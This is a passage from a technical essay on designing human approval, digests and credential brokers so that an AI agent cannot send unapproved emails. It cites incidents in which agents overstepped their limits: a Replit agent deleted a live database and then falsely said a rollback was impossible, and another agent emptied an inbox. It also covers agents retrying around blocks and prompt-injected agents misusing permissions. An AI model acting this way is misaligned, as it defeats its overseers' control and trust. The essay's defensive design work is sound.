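An outage of the approval service affects every held message at once. In Hartman's draft, the system still allows low-risk requests that need no human approval, but denies all others. The firm's delivery notices would still go out, but its refund emails would not. For new requests, immediate denial is better than a two-hour wait because the agent learns at once that nobody can answer. For emails already held, the firm could pause the timeout until the service is back. Nothing would go out in the meantime, and the outage wouldn't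 cause emails to be rejected before the employee had a chance to read them.

Hartman also provides an emergency override that lets two people together bypass the policy. The override expires after 30 minutes by default, the log still records everything, and a review must follow. This gives staff an official way to send the heater warning during an outage, so they have less reason to build a secret workaround.

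Some outages aren't obvious, such as when a notification service accepts requests but never delivers the notifications. An unusual rise in expired messages can be a sign of this. If one or two of the firm's messages normally expire each day and six expire before lunch, someone should check whether notifications are arriving.

### Telling the agent that nobody answered

An agent should respond differently to an expired message than to a refused one. If the employee rejects the £85 refund, something is wrong with the proposal and the agent should change it or drop it, whereas an expired email means only that nobody answered in time. An agent that treats the two alike might abandon a customer who is owed money, or resubmit an email that a person has already turned down.

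Exchange keeps the results apart. The sender gets a rejection message, to which the moderator can add an explanation, or a different message if the request expired. Hartman's log format also has separate entries for "denied" and "timed_out". Zap is less clear, because the agent reads that its tool call was "rejected: approval timeout". That does give the reason, but a model might respond mainly to the word "rejected". The firm's broker could return something like this:

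```
status:         expired
sent:           no
human decision: none
resubmit:       once, after 09:00 tomorrow
complaint:      keep open
```

After a refusal, the result returned to the agent should include the approver's reason and an instruction not to try sending the same content another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar instruction. When an automated reviewer blocks an action by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent is told to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A mistaken block then usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. Since an agent might ignore this instruction, the system also needs to limit repeated attempts.

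Claude Code stops the model and escalates to a person after three consecutive denials or 20 total in a session. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process. The first limit catches an agent that keeps retrying a blocked action, while the second catches one that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones. An agent that repeatedly had two actions denied and then one permitted would never reach three consecutive denials, but it would reach its 20th denial on the 29th action.

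The firm could use the same limits for refusals, but it should count expiries separately. With an ordinary two-hour clock, about 28 messages a day expire because nobody is at work, so a limit of 20 would stop the agent within a day even if every message was fine.

Resubmissions of expired messages also need a limit. If the agent first submitted the refund email at 18:00 and resubmitted it each time it expired, seven requests would expire before the employee saw the eighth at 9:00. The broker could allow one resubmission per order and purpose, and then put the complaint on the employee's task list. Hartman also limits how many approval requests an agent can make in a given period. The broker has to keep these counts itself, because the agent may no longer have a record of its earlier attempts.

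## What the approver sees and what the approval covers

The employee's click on Approve at 15:58 protects the firm only if she saw the message that the broker will send, not just the agent's description of it, and if her approval covers only that message. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked people to approve individual actions. Such a system can still show only a one-line summary, or treat one approval as permission for whatever the agent does next.

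### Why the agent's description is not enough

The model that wrote the email also writes the description, so one mistake can affect both. If the agent has misread the order and promises a refund of £850, its description might be "refund for the full order value", which sounds right.

An agent's account can also be false. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. The missing safeguards listed in the slides include showing a human the exact database change before running it.

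Hartman's draft deals with this problem in the policy. Each request includes a justification, such as "Post weekly standup summary", which the policy must ignore because an agent under an attacker's control could write a very persuasive one. The policy bases decisions on the agent's identity, the service and action requested, the agent's usual behavior and the level of approval required. The justification is logged to help with later investigations.

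Under the draft, the human approver sees the agent's identity, the action, its scope and the justification. The request has no field for the message itself. In the draft's example, an approver would see that an agent wants to post a standup summary in a channel called #engineering, but she wouldn't see the post. She would have little to judge except the justification, which is too unreliable for the policy, according to the draft. Hartman therefore goes too far in concluding that no risk remains if developers follow the draft.

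### The approval screen

CopilotKit's *Governed Action Approval UI*, a guide for developers of agent interfaces, recommends showing what the agent wants to do, why, which policy decision applied, and what happens after each answer. An email needs more detail. The firm's page could look like this:

```
FROM       orders@firm.example
TO         j.marsh@mail.example       customer on order 4471
CC         claims@courier.example     NEW: never written to before
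BCC        none
REPLY TO   "My parcel arrived broken"           [open thread]
SUBJECT    Your refund for order 4471
FILES      none

  Dear Ms Marsh,
  We are sorry that your parcel arrived broken.
  We will refund £85 to your card.

HELD BECAUSE   the message promises money
ORDER RECORD   paid £85, no earlier refund      [open order]
ANSWER BY      16:10

WRITTEN BY THE AGENT, NOT CHECKED
  Customer reported damage. Courier copied in for the claim.

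[Approve]     [Edit]     [Reject]
```

The page should show every address in full, including blind copies, which the other recipients can't see. A name alone isn't enough, because a sender can put any name next to any address. The page should also mark new recipients, which the broker should identify from its own sending records. Here the mark gives the employee a reason to check whether the courier needs a copy for its claim or the agent is about to give a customer's details to a stranger. If an address belongs to a mailing list, the page should also say how many people will receive the email.

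She also needs to see the thread, because a polite, accurate reply can still answer the wrong complaint. The page should include any earlier messages quoted in the reply, since they may contain internal remarks. It should show each link's full destination and open attachments from the stored copy, because a file called `invoice.pdf` may contain someone else's invoice.

The agent's explanation comes last, under its own label and in plain text, so that nothing in it can be formatted to look like part of the page. It can still help the approver understand, for example, why the courier is copied in. The payment figures come directly from the order system, so she can check the £85 without relying on the agent.

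CopilotKit advises developers to keep the data for an approval request small, but an email with attachments is large. The firm can put only the message number in the request and have the approval page fetch the stored email from the broker. Phone notifications should also carry only the message number and open that page, because an Approve button beside a shortened preview would make it easy for the approver to approve text she hasn't seen.

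### Computing and checking a digest

An accurate approval screen doesn't help if the message can change after the employee reads it. The broker can detect a change with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the message. SHA-256, a common method, turns any input into 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins `2cf24dba`, while that of "Hello" begins `185f8db3`. Two inputs can share a digest, but with 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, nobody can realistically expect to find such a pair.

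For the refund email, the process has six steps.

1. The broker completes the message, including the sender's address and any standard footer.
2. It puts the fields in a fixed order, with their names: from, to, cc, bcc, thread, subject, body, attachments. Without the names, moving an address from cc to bcc could leave the digest unchanged. For attachments, it includes a digest of each file's contents.
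3. It computes the digest of the whole record, here called A, and stores the message and the digest where the agent can't write.
4. The approval page loads the stored message along with digest A.
5. When the employee clicks Approve, the page returns the message number, her answer and digest A. The broker recomputes the digest from the stored message. If the result is also A, the broker records that she approved A.
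6. After the second policy check, the broker computes the digest once more, compares it with the one she approved, and sends the stored copy. It marks the approval as used, so the approval can't release another email.

Suppose a software fault adds a second copy address at 15:50, while she has the page open. The stored message now has a different digest, B. Her click returns A, so the broker refuses the approval and shows her the changed email. If the fault occurs after her click, the comparison in step 6 stops the message.

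| What changes after approval | Does the digest change? | What the broker does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a recipient | yes | refuses to send |
| £85 becomes £850 | yes | refuses to send |
| A different file replaces an attachment of the same name | yes | refuses to send |
| The text of a linked web page | no | sends the email |
| More people join a mailing list on the "to" line | no | sends the email |

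The digest can't detect the last two changes because they happen outside the message. The firm can attach a copy of a document instead of linking to it, and replace a mailing list with its individual addresses before holding the email.

If the broker always sends its own stored copy, a digest adds little to a small system with one approval page except evidence for the log. It is more useful when there are several screens or services, because the displayed message can differ from the approved one at any of them.

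TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from the open-source content management system, describes two gaps in the system's approval checks. The approval inbox checked a digest, but a second screen, the Tool Playground, sent back only a run number and an answer, so someone could approve actions there that the screen had never displayed. Even in the inbox, the check ran before the software claimed the run, so the actions could change in between. The digest check needs to happen in the same indivisible step as the status change that claims the run.

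TYPO3 moved the computation into one small component, which both the display code and the verification code use. The digest covers only the pending actions, because the transcript and counters change every round and including them would void valid approvals. The record also describes a separate fault: the software carried on when it failed to save an approval, so a destructive action could run with nothing saved to show who had approved it. The firm's broker should save the approval before sending, and refuse to send if the save fails.

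### When someone edits the message

Suppose the employee sees that the refund should be £80 and corrects the text. Her edit creates a new message with its own digest, and the policy has to run on it because an edit can break a rule that the original obeyed. The page then shows her the finished version for her to approve. If the firm requires a second person to approve some messages, that person must see the edited version too. The broker should also give the agent the final wording. Otherwise the agent may arrange a payment of £85 after the customer has been promised £80.

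Software can edit messages as well. In Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a policy engine can return the verdict "transform", which replaces the original content, for example with a redacted version. If redaction happened after the approval, the customer would receive a text that nobody had approved. All rewriting therefore has to finish before the broker computes the digest, and the second policy check mustn't rewrite anything.

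### A precedent in payments

Banks in the European Union already have to tie a customer's consent to a particular transaction. For an online payment, Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both and must stop working if either changes. The regulation's term for this is dynamic linking.

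Approval of a payment only needs to cover the recipient and the amount, but any sentence in an email can do harm, so approval of an email has to cover the whole message.

Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes a related arrangement for businesses that use its payment service. An administrator can require a second person's approval for actions such as creating a refund. Stripe interrupts the action, asks a designated reviewer, and completes the action itself if the reviewer approves. The requester doesn't submit the refund again, so there is no second submission that could differ from the first.

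Hartman's draft gives weaker protection here, because the temporary credential usually goes to the agent, which then contacts the service itself. The log's digest covers the agent's request but not the post. The approver has therefore agreed to a minute of access, during which the agent could post something quite different from a standup summary.

### Designs that bind approval to an action

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes that the approver sign the action with a key that only she holds. The signature covers:

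- the digest of the action
- the policy that applied
- a random number used for this approval only
- the system that may accept the approval
- the period in which it is valid.

This adds protection against someone who can write to the broker's database. They could replace both the stored email and its digest, and the broker's comparison would still succeed, but they couldn't produce the employee's signature on the new digest.

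The signature also serves as evidence outside the firm. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an earlier version of the draft, points out that auditors otherwise have to trust logs kept by the party they are examining. It adds that some existing sign-in standards authorize a general scope of access, and one can demand a fresh sign-in before a sensitive operation, but none leaves a named person's signature on the exact action. The digest and an ordinary log are probably enough for an £85 refund, but a firm whose agent sends legal notices has more reason to want signatures that outsiders can check.

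Two other proposals from August 2026, both individual drafts rather than agreed standards, also work at the level of single actions. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) would authorize an action with its specific values, given current facts such as the budget already spent. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a digest for actions that a human has approved, with "domain separation", which generally means including a label for the digest's purpose so that a digest made for one purpose can't pass for another.

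Microsoft's policy engine also has an "escalate" verdict, which requires the software running the agent to send the action to an approval service, or block it if none is available. The specification's overview doesn't explain what ties the service's answer to the action, so a firm using the engine would need to check that its approval service compares digests.

### The right recipient and the wrong text

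Metere proposes a way to check after a run whether an approval gate worked. The software lists every change it can observe in the agent's environment and, separately, every action that the log records as approved and carried out. The two lists must match one for one, by operation and target. An unmatched change means something bypassed the gate. An unmatched log entry means that an action failed silently or that the entry is false. An action that hit the wrong target leaves an unmatched item in both lists.

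Metere tested the check on 27,000 simulated runs, of which 21,600 contained a deliberate fault of one of these kinds. The check caught every fault and raised no false alarms. But it can't detect a change to an action's content if the target stays the same, and none of the faults were of that kind. In Metere's example, someone approves adding one line to a log file and the software writes a different line to the same file. The operation and the target match, so the run passes.

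The firm could run the same check by comparing its approval log with its sent folder. If the employee approved £85 and the customer received £850, both lists would still contain one email to Ms Marsh. Metere says catching this needs a further check on content, such as a classifier. For emails, the firm could more simply match the digest along with the operation and the target, and the £850 email would then fail the check.

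This comparison detects the fault only after the email has been sent, so it supplements the check before sending. A digest also cannot detect an error that was already in the text the employee approved.

### Who may answer

The approver should have authority over the message and know enough to judge it. A sample policy in Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* sends every email to a security team for approval. That team might spot a suspicious attachment, but it wouldn't know whether Ms Marsh's parcel was broken. Hartman's draft can also route requests by service, so billing requests go to the finance team.

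An agent must not approve its own message. Overslash, whose software handles approvals for agents, excludes the requesting agent by default. The originating user or an administrator can answer the request. An agent higher up the same chain can also answer, within its own permissions, and a user can turn on self-approval for a particular connection. If a firm wants a person to read its refund emails, neither kind of agent approval is enough. An agent that approves another agent's email is an automated reviewer, and the log should record it as one.

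A small firm may have only one suitable approver, who may also have given the agent its task. She can still catch the agent's errors, but nobody else checks for her own. Stripe requires a second person, which addresses that risk.

### How the approver proves who she is

For routine messages, the employee can sign in to the approval page with her work account. For high-risk requests, Hartman requires FIDO2/WebAuthn, a standard in which a security key or a phone signs a challenge from the website. The draft rules out codes sent by text message or generated by an authenticator app. An employee can be tricked into typing such a code into a fake page, but a security key's signature works only for the site where she registered the key. Hartman lists theft of the key as the remaining risk.

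The challenge can include the message's digest, so that one signature proves both who answered and which message they approved. But an ordinary security key can't display an email, so the approver still relies on the page to show the text that the digest represents. The agent must therefore not be able to alter that page.

The answer must then be sent from the page to the broker. Stackbone, a software vendor, protects this step with a keyed hash, which the approval service computes from the time and content of the answer and a secret key. The receiving program recomputes the hash with the same key and rejects the answer if the results differ or if the timestamp is more than five minutes old. Passing this check proves that the answer came from the approval service, but not that the right person clicked.

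Stackbone's sample code also shows how binding can fail at the last step. The approved data contains an order number and an amount, but the code passes only the order number to the function that issues the refund. That function has to get the amount from somewhere else, and that amount may differ from the one the person approved.

### Keeping the answer away from the agent

The firm's agent reads and writes in the shared mailbox. If the broker accepted an email saying "approved" from that mailbox, it couldn't tell whether the employee or the agent had written it. A chat channel has the same weakness if the broker checks only the text of a reply. The agent could send a false approval by mistake, for example if it misread "fine, but check the amount first" as a yes.

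The approver's answer should therefore go from the signed-in page to the broker without passing through the agent, its harness or any account the agent controls. Overslash's approval links require a sign-in, so a notification containing one could safely go to the shared mailbox.

Microsoft (2026) plans an approval step for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The request will appear in the channel where people use the agent, such as a Teams chat, and will describe what the agent intends to do. The user will be able to approve one action, approve for the session or refuse. Before using this step for outbound messages, a firm should confirm that the request shows the message's full text and that the platform takes the answer from a signed-in person's click, not from words in the chat.

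## How a broker sends messages without giving the agent the credentials

By 15:58 the employee has approved the refund email, and it has passed the second policy check. Sending it still requires the mailbox credential, which only the broker holds.

### One request through the broker

1. The agent identifies itself. One broker may serve several agents, so it has to know which one is asking and for whom. Desai (2026), in *Secure Access Control for AI Agents*, describes Onyx Craft, an open-source agent product. Its broker recognizes each agent's environment by its network address and refuses requests from any address it doesn't know.
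2. The policy decides, in this case to hold the refund email. Onyx Craft pauses a request at this stage, before attaching any credential. If a fault released the request early, the mail service would refuse it.
3. The broker attaches the credential. After the approval and the second check, it takes the mailbox token from encrypted storage, adds it to the request and contacts the mail service. Onyx Craft's broker also renews expired tokens, and it blocks the request if it can't find the right one.
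4. The mail service answers, sometimes with very little. Microsoft's *message send* documents a reply that consists of the code 202, meaning "accepted", and no text. The broker can record that the service took the email, but not that Ms Marsh received it.
5. The broker filters the reply and returns what is left. The agent needs only the message number and the result. An error report might repeat parts of the request, including the credential, so the broker should pass on a fixed list of fields and drop everything else.

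For many services, the broker can get a credential only if the user grants access. Posta's *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* explains how a proxy called agentgateway handles this. The first time an agent calls a service such as GitHub, the proxy has no token for that user, so it returns an error with a web link. The user opens the link in a browser and grants access. The proxy then stores the token for that user and service and attaches it to later calls, without giving it to the agent.

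### The two halves of Hartman's broker

Kenneth Hartman's Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A) is the most detailed public design for such a broker among those discussed here. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman wrote it alone in March 2026 and intended it to be "informational", not a standard. The first version was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and it is unclear whether a revision has replaced it. Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026) is a separate proposal on a similar subject.

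CB4A divides the broker into two parts. The policy decision point evaluates each request and has no access to credentials. The credential delivery point can open the vault, the protected store of real credentials, but makes no policy decisions. It acts only on decisions signed by the policy decision point.

Hartman claims that an intruder who takes over one half doesn't gain the other, but the protection is uneven. An intruder in the delivery point could take credentials and ignore the policy. An intruder in the decision point would see no credentials, but could sign an approval for any request, and the delivery point would act on it. For held messages, the firm can close this second gap by having the delivery point check the employee's signature on the message's digest as well as the policy's decision.

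### Proxy, short-lived token or wrapped credential

CB4A offers three ways to give an agent access to a service.

| Model | What the agent receives | What contacts the service | Hartman's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: proxy | no credential | the broker | use where isolation matters most, or where a service has no short-lived tokens |
| B: short-lived token | a temporary token with narrow permissions | the agent | use by default |
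| C: wrapped credential | the real credential, which the broker later revokes | the agent | use only for old services with no alternative |

Model C is the weakest, because if the revocation fails, the agent keeps a working credential indefinitely.

The case for Model B is that it limits what a thief can take. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that reads performance figures from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a ticket and posts to Slack. If the agent held four permanent credentials, anyone who took it over would have access to all four services. Under Model B, the agent requests a new token at each step, so a thief who took it over during the first step would find one token, which can only read performance figures and expires within 60 seconds.

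CB4A adds a protection called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession). The agent creates a secret key, the broker ties the token to that key, and the agent signs every request with it. Someone who steals the token can't use it without the key.

### What a 60-second token permits

Short-lived tokens suit the performance figures because everything the token permits is about equally harmless. But a token for sending email would let the agent send any email it could write, not just the approved one about the refund.

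Suppose the broker gives the agent a 60-second mailbox token at 15:58, after the employee has approved the refund. Google describes its `gmail.send` permission as "Send email on your behalf", without any limit on the recipient or the text. If each email takes half a second to send, the agent has time to send the approved one and 119 others. It could also send a different text from the one she approved.

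A token that expires after five seconds would still give the agent time to send ten emails. DPoP doesn't help either, because the agent has both the key and the token. A single-use token would limit the agent to one email, but it might not be the email the employee approved.

The firm's policy lets delivery notices go out without approval, but under Model B each notice would still need its own token. That token would have the same permission as one for a refund email, so the agent could use it to promise a customer money without approval. If each of the agent's 400 daily messages came with a 60-second token, then for up to 400 minutes a day it could send any email it wrote.

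The threats Hartman lists do include requests shaped to qualify for automatic approval. His remedies include limiting how often an agent can ask and looking for suspicious patterns across agents. He also recommends searching each service's logs for calls made without one of the broker's tokens, but that search would miss these emails because the agent would have sent them with a valid token.

He also sketches a future token that would contain a digest of the agent's request and that services would check directly. An agent could safely hold such a token if the request included the message's digest and the mail service refused any email that didn't match. But mail services would first have to adopt the scheme, and CB4A's request format has no place for the message.

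For now, a firm that wants to approve each message must not give the agent any credential that can send messages. The firm can use Model A, where the proxy holds the agent's request until someone approves it. Or the broker can store the message and send it itself once it is approved, which works better for waits of hours.

Posta also argues that the proxy should be the default, not the exception Hartman makes it. He helps build such a proxy, but his reasons are good. Under Model B the agent still has a real credential in memory, and DPoP works only if the service checks the signature on every request. According to Posta, the overwhelming majority of online services don't. Hartman's rule is to put a proxy in front of services that lack DPoP, so if Posta is right, the exception would cover most services. Both of Posta's reasons concern stolen credentials, but the problem with the 60-second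 token would remain even if nobody ever stole one.

The firm can still use short-lived tokens for reading. Google's `gmail.readonly` permission would let the agent read a complaint thread but not reply to it.

### A general proxy or a narrow function

A broker can forward almost any web request, or it can offer the agent one function that sends email.

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes the general kind of broker, using the company's open-source Agent Vault as an example. The agent gets a placeholder such as `__github_token__` instead of a real token, and a standard setting directs its web traffic to the broker. The broker identifies the agent, finds the rule for the destination, decrypts the real token and replaces the placeholder with it. GitHub then receives an ordinary request. Onyx Craft works in much the same way, with the placeholder `replaced_by_egress_proxy`.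 If a request bypasses the broker, it carries only the placeholder, and the service rejects it.

With this design, the agent can keep using its existing tools, and the developer doesn't have to configure the broker for the way each service accepts credentials. But Agent Vault replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, and the text of an email is part of the request that sends it. If the agent copied the placeholder into the refund email by mistake, the broker could send Ms Marsh the real token. A broker for messages should therefore replace the placeholder only in the field meant for the credential.

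A general proxy must also be able to read messages to hold them for approval. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so Onyx Craft's proxy decrypts each request using a certificate authority that the agent's environment trusts. It determines from the request whether the agent is reading or sending mail, and shows the approver the recipients, subject and text. If it recognizes the app but not the action, a person decides whether to allow the request.

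Microsoft accepts a new Outlook draft in two formats, one of which encodes the whole email, so the proxy has to decode both. A program can then send the draft with a second request that contains only the draft's identifier. If the proxy held this request, it would have no text to show the employee, and the agent could change the draft while she was deciding. The proxy would have to fetch the draft and send its own copy, or refuse to send drafts this way.

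A narrow function avoids most of these difficulties. The firm's could look like this:

```
send_order_reply(order, subject, body)

The broker fills in:
    from       orders@firm.example
    to         the address on the order record
    cc, bcc    none
    thread     the customer's complaint
```

The broker itself writes the request to the mail service, so it has nothing to decode. The agent can't choose the recipient or copy in anyone else. If the courier needs a copy for a claim, the firm has to write another function. The firm also has to maintain these functions, and ordinary mail software won't use them. These drawbacks are minor for a firm that sends only a few kinds of email. An agent that works with forty services would need a general proxy for most of them, but it could still have a narrow function for sending mail.

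Restricting a function to one narrow action does not ensure that a person approves that action. OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Outlook draft after explicit user confirmation* documents a function that sends one draft when the caller includes `confirmSend: true`. If the agent is the caller, it can supply this confirmation itself. The firm's function has no such field, because the confirmation has to come from the approval page. The OpenWork documentation does handle uncertain outcomes well, since its sample error for a failed call gives the outcome as "unknown" and marks the call as unsafe to retry.

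### Permission to write drafts but not send them

In a simpler arrangement, the agent writes drafts in the mailbox and a person sends them. Whether this works depends on the mail service.

| Task | Gmail | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft | `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` or full mailbox access | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Send a message | `gmail.send` or any of the three above | `Mail.Send` |
| Create drafts without being able to send | no such permission listed | `Mail.ReadWrite` without `Mail.Send` |

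Creating a Gmail draft requires one of three permissions, according to Google's reference page *Method*, and Google describes all three as also allowing sending. An agent that can save a Gmail draft directly can therefore send it too. The agent has to submit its text to the broker instead, which stores the draft outside the mailbox.

Microsoft separates permission to draft email from permission to send it. Sending an existing draft requires `Mail.Send`, and Microsoft lists no other permission that allows it. A variant of the drafting permission covers shared mailboxes like the firm's, and its description, reproduced in *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, explicitly excludes sending.

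But these permissions also let the agent read, change and delete mail, so an agent limited to drafts could still empty an inbox as Yue's did. It may also be able to alter messages that have already arrived, so the complaint that the employee reads beside a draft could differ from what the customer wrote. According to *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), Microsoft will begin to block changes to the subject, body and recipients of non-draft messages on 31 December 2026, unless the program has a higher permission that an administrator must grant. Drafts will remain editable, so the agent could also change one after the employee reads it and before she sends it.

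A drafts folder also has no policy or timeout. The employee would have to send all 400 messages herself, including the delivery notices. A firm that uses Outlook could use both safeguards by giving the agent permission to draft and only the broker permission to send.

### Delay, outages and concentrated credentials

A proxy adds a second network connection to every call. Infisical points out that an agent can make hundreds of calls in a row, and recommends placing the broker close to the agent. If the proxy added 50 milliseconds to each of 300 calls, the task would take 15 seconds longer. The delay hardly matters for a held message, which may wait two hours for the employee's decision.

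A broker failure can also stop all outgoing mail. CB4A refuses requests if the decision point, the delivery point, the vault or the log is unavailable. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are working 99.6% of the time, leaving nearly three hours of outage in a 30-day month. A single program that did all four jobs with the same reliability would be down for about 43 minutes, but an intruder would need to take over only that program.

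The most serious drawback is that one component now has access to all the credentials. Posta's proxy keeps its users' tokens in a database, which he admits is a high-value target. His company encrypts the tokens and has a separate component authorize each decryption. Hartman rates a takeover of the delivery point as critical. He requires the delivery point to erase each credential from memory after use, but accepts that it must hold the credential briefly. He also plants canary credentials, which are fakes that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to use one raises an alarm.

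Hartman's example of the danger is LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many AI providers and holds their keys. Its Python package has more than 95 million monthly downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. On 24 March 2026 attackers put credential-stealing code into two new versions, which were uploaded at 10:39 UTC according to an NHS Digital alert. PyPI, the public store for Python packages, quarantined the versions at 13:38. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that installing the later version was enough to run the malicious code, even if no program used the package. The UAE Cyber Security Council thinks the attackers probably got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner used in automated software builds.

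Hartman argues that the attack succeeded because LiteLLM concentrated permanent credentials in one place. That concentration could make the losses worse on a machine that ran LiteLLM as a gateway, but the attack did not depend on it. The code took passwords and keys from any machine that installed the package, whether or not the machine held other people's credentials. Hartman estimates that the campaign affected about 500,000 corporate identities, but he gives no source, so the figure is hard to assess.

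Such a package would do the firm more damage on the broker's machine, where a thief could take every credential the broker can decrypt, than on the agent's machine, where the thief would find placeholders. The broker should therefore rely on few outside packages. Waiting a day before installing new versions would have avoided both bad LiteLLM releases, although the firm would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

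The firm can also limit the damage from a stolen token by giving the broker few permissions. With a token for `gmail.send` alone, a thief could write to customers in the firm's name but couldn't read their messages. If the broker needs to look for an identifier in sent mail after a lost reply, it can use a second token for `gmail.metadata`, which shows email headers but not body text.

### The confused deputy

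Even if nobody can steal the credential, the agent can ask the broker to use it for the wrong purpose. Norm Hardy described this kind of problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could tell it where to save debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was the deputy because it used its own authority to carry out a user's instruction, without checking whether the user was entitled to the result.

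Cloud services can have the same fault. Hartman recounts that in February 2024 two SANS instructors, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, reported such a fault in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security service with access to many customers' systems. Under certain conditions, the service could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders. Microsoft rated the fault critical.

Hartman calls agents confused deputies because text in an email or document can lead them to misuse their permissions. When a broker takes over those permissions, it can become the confused deputy instead. Suppose a stranger writes to the firm asking for the details of order 4471. The agent drafts a reply containing them, and the broker sends it using a valid credential that neither the stranger nor the agent had. Desai's claim that an agent can't misuse credentials it doesn't possess is therefore too strong. He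 adds, more accurately, that a broker can't stop an agent from being deceived and can only limit what the deception achieves.

To prevent this, the broker has to check what the person behind each request is allowed to do, not just what the broker's own credentials allow. Posta's proxy looks up tokens by user and service, so a request made for Alice uses Alice's token. Onyx Craft checks that a request needing approval comes from a session belonging to the user who owns the agent's environment. Infisical recommends keeping the broker on a private network, because anyone who can reach a public broker might be able to make authenticated calls through it.

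Checks on the user help the firm less, because its agent answers every customer from the same mailbox. The broker has to identify which customer a message concerns. The function `send_order_reply` takes the address from the order record, so a reply about order 4471 can go only to Ms Marsh, whoever asked for it. The agent could still include another customer's details in the body, so a person or program has to check the text.

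## Separating the agent from the broker and closing other routes

A broker protects the firm only if the agent can't control or bypass it. If the agent can edit the broker's rules or reach a mail service some other way, the refund email may go out even if the employee rejects it.

### A test for trust domains

A trust domain is a set of components in which whoever controls one can control the others. The agent's trust domain includes everything an attacker could change after taking full control of the agent's program, files, user account and every service it is signed in to. This test also covers a faulty update or a model that takes actions it shouldn't, since neither can do more than that attacker could.

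Okta, which sells sign-in software, uses the term differently, to mean everything that one identity provider manages. Two systems can share an identity provider and still pass the test here.

| What must lie outside the agent's domain | What could happen if it lay inside |
|---|---|
| Credentials | mail leaves without passing the broker |
| Policy | the rule that holds refund promises disappears |
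| Held messages | a message's text or status changes while it waits |
| Approval channel | an approval arrives that the employee never gave |
| Log | the record of a sent message vanishes |
| Means of updating the broker | any of the above, after the next update |

The firm also has to protect its order records from the agent, because `send_order_reply` and the approval page both rely on them. If the agent can edit orders, it can choose who receives a message by changing the address on the order. If it enters a wrong payment figure, the employee will check the message against that same wrong figure. The agent should therefore have read-only access to addresses and payments.

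An agent's current permissions don't show what access it could gain by changing them. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever reach a certain file. Answering this means checking whether he has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may change that, and so on. Suppose the firm's agent can't write to the policy file, but the broker reloads that file every night from a code repository where the agent can save changes. The agent then controls the policy, with a delay of up to a day. A cloud administrator account that can reset permissions on the broker's machine creates the same problem. Firms that use a coding agent to maintain their own software need to be especially careful, because its ordinary work includes changing repositories.

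If the employee approves messages in a browser on the laptop where the agent runs, whoever controls the laptop can approve messages through her signed-in session. She should use another device, such as her phone. The control that stops the agent should also be on another device, because Yue had to run to her computer to kill the processes.

Even when everything in the table is outside the agent's environment, someone who controls that environment can submit requests in the agent's name. Hartman writes in his draft that an intruder on the agent's side of the policy component can submit requests but can't approve them. The broker would still send any message the policy allows without human approval. For delivery notices, the firm can limit the damage by using fixed wording and letting the agent supply only the order number.

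### Degrees of separation

How much protection remains after a takeover depends on what the agent and the broker share. The kernel, the core of an operating system, keeps programs out of one another's memory and files. A container gives a program its own files and network settings but shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, run by a program called a hypervisor.

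| Where the broker runs | What stands if someone takes over the agent's program | What stands if they also take over the kernel beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | nothing | nothing |
| Under another user account | the broker and its data, if the agent has no administrator rights | nothing |
| In another container on the same computer | the broker and its data, if the agent's container can't control the host | nothing |
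| In another virtual machine on the same computer | the broker and its data | the broker and its data, unless the hypervisor also has a flaw |
| On a separate computer | the broker and its data | the broker and its data |

Each row also holds only if the broker handles malformed requests safely. A separate computer gives no protection if the agent can sign in to it as an administrator.

A gate inside the agent's own process can still catch ordinary mistakes, such as an email to the wrong customer. But Saltzer and Schroeder warn against treating mistake prevention as security. Many unprotected systems they knew of had such features, and a determined user could get past them.

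Infisical objects to putting the agent and the broker in two containers on one computer, because a single exploitable flaw in the shared kernel would defeat the whole design. Infisical runs its own broker on a separate host. The objection fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which says to minimize what several users share and depend on, because anything shared is a possible path between them.

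A single user may reasonably accept that risk. If someone runs one agent on a laptop for personal email, the most likely failure is probably a message the owner didn't want, and a second user account or container is enough to keep the credentials away from that agent. Hartman allows for running every component on one workstation, but he goes too far in saying that the trust model is identical to a large company's, because his own threat list includes shared development machines without container isolation as a remaining risk.

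I would put the firm's broker on a separate computer, because the agent reads text from strangers all day and the mailbox holds other people's details. A single user should also reconsider where the broker runs when switching to a more capable model, which might be better at finding kernel flaws.

### Two precedents from SSH

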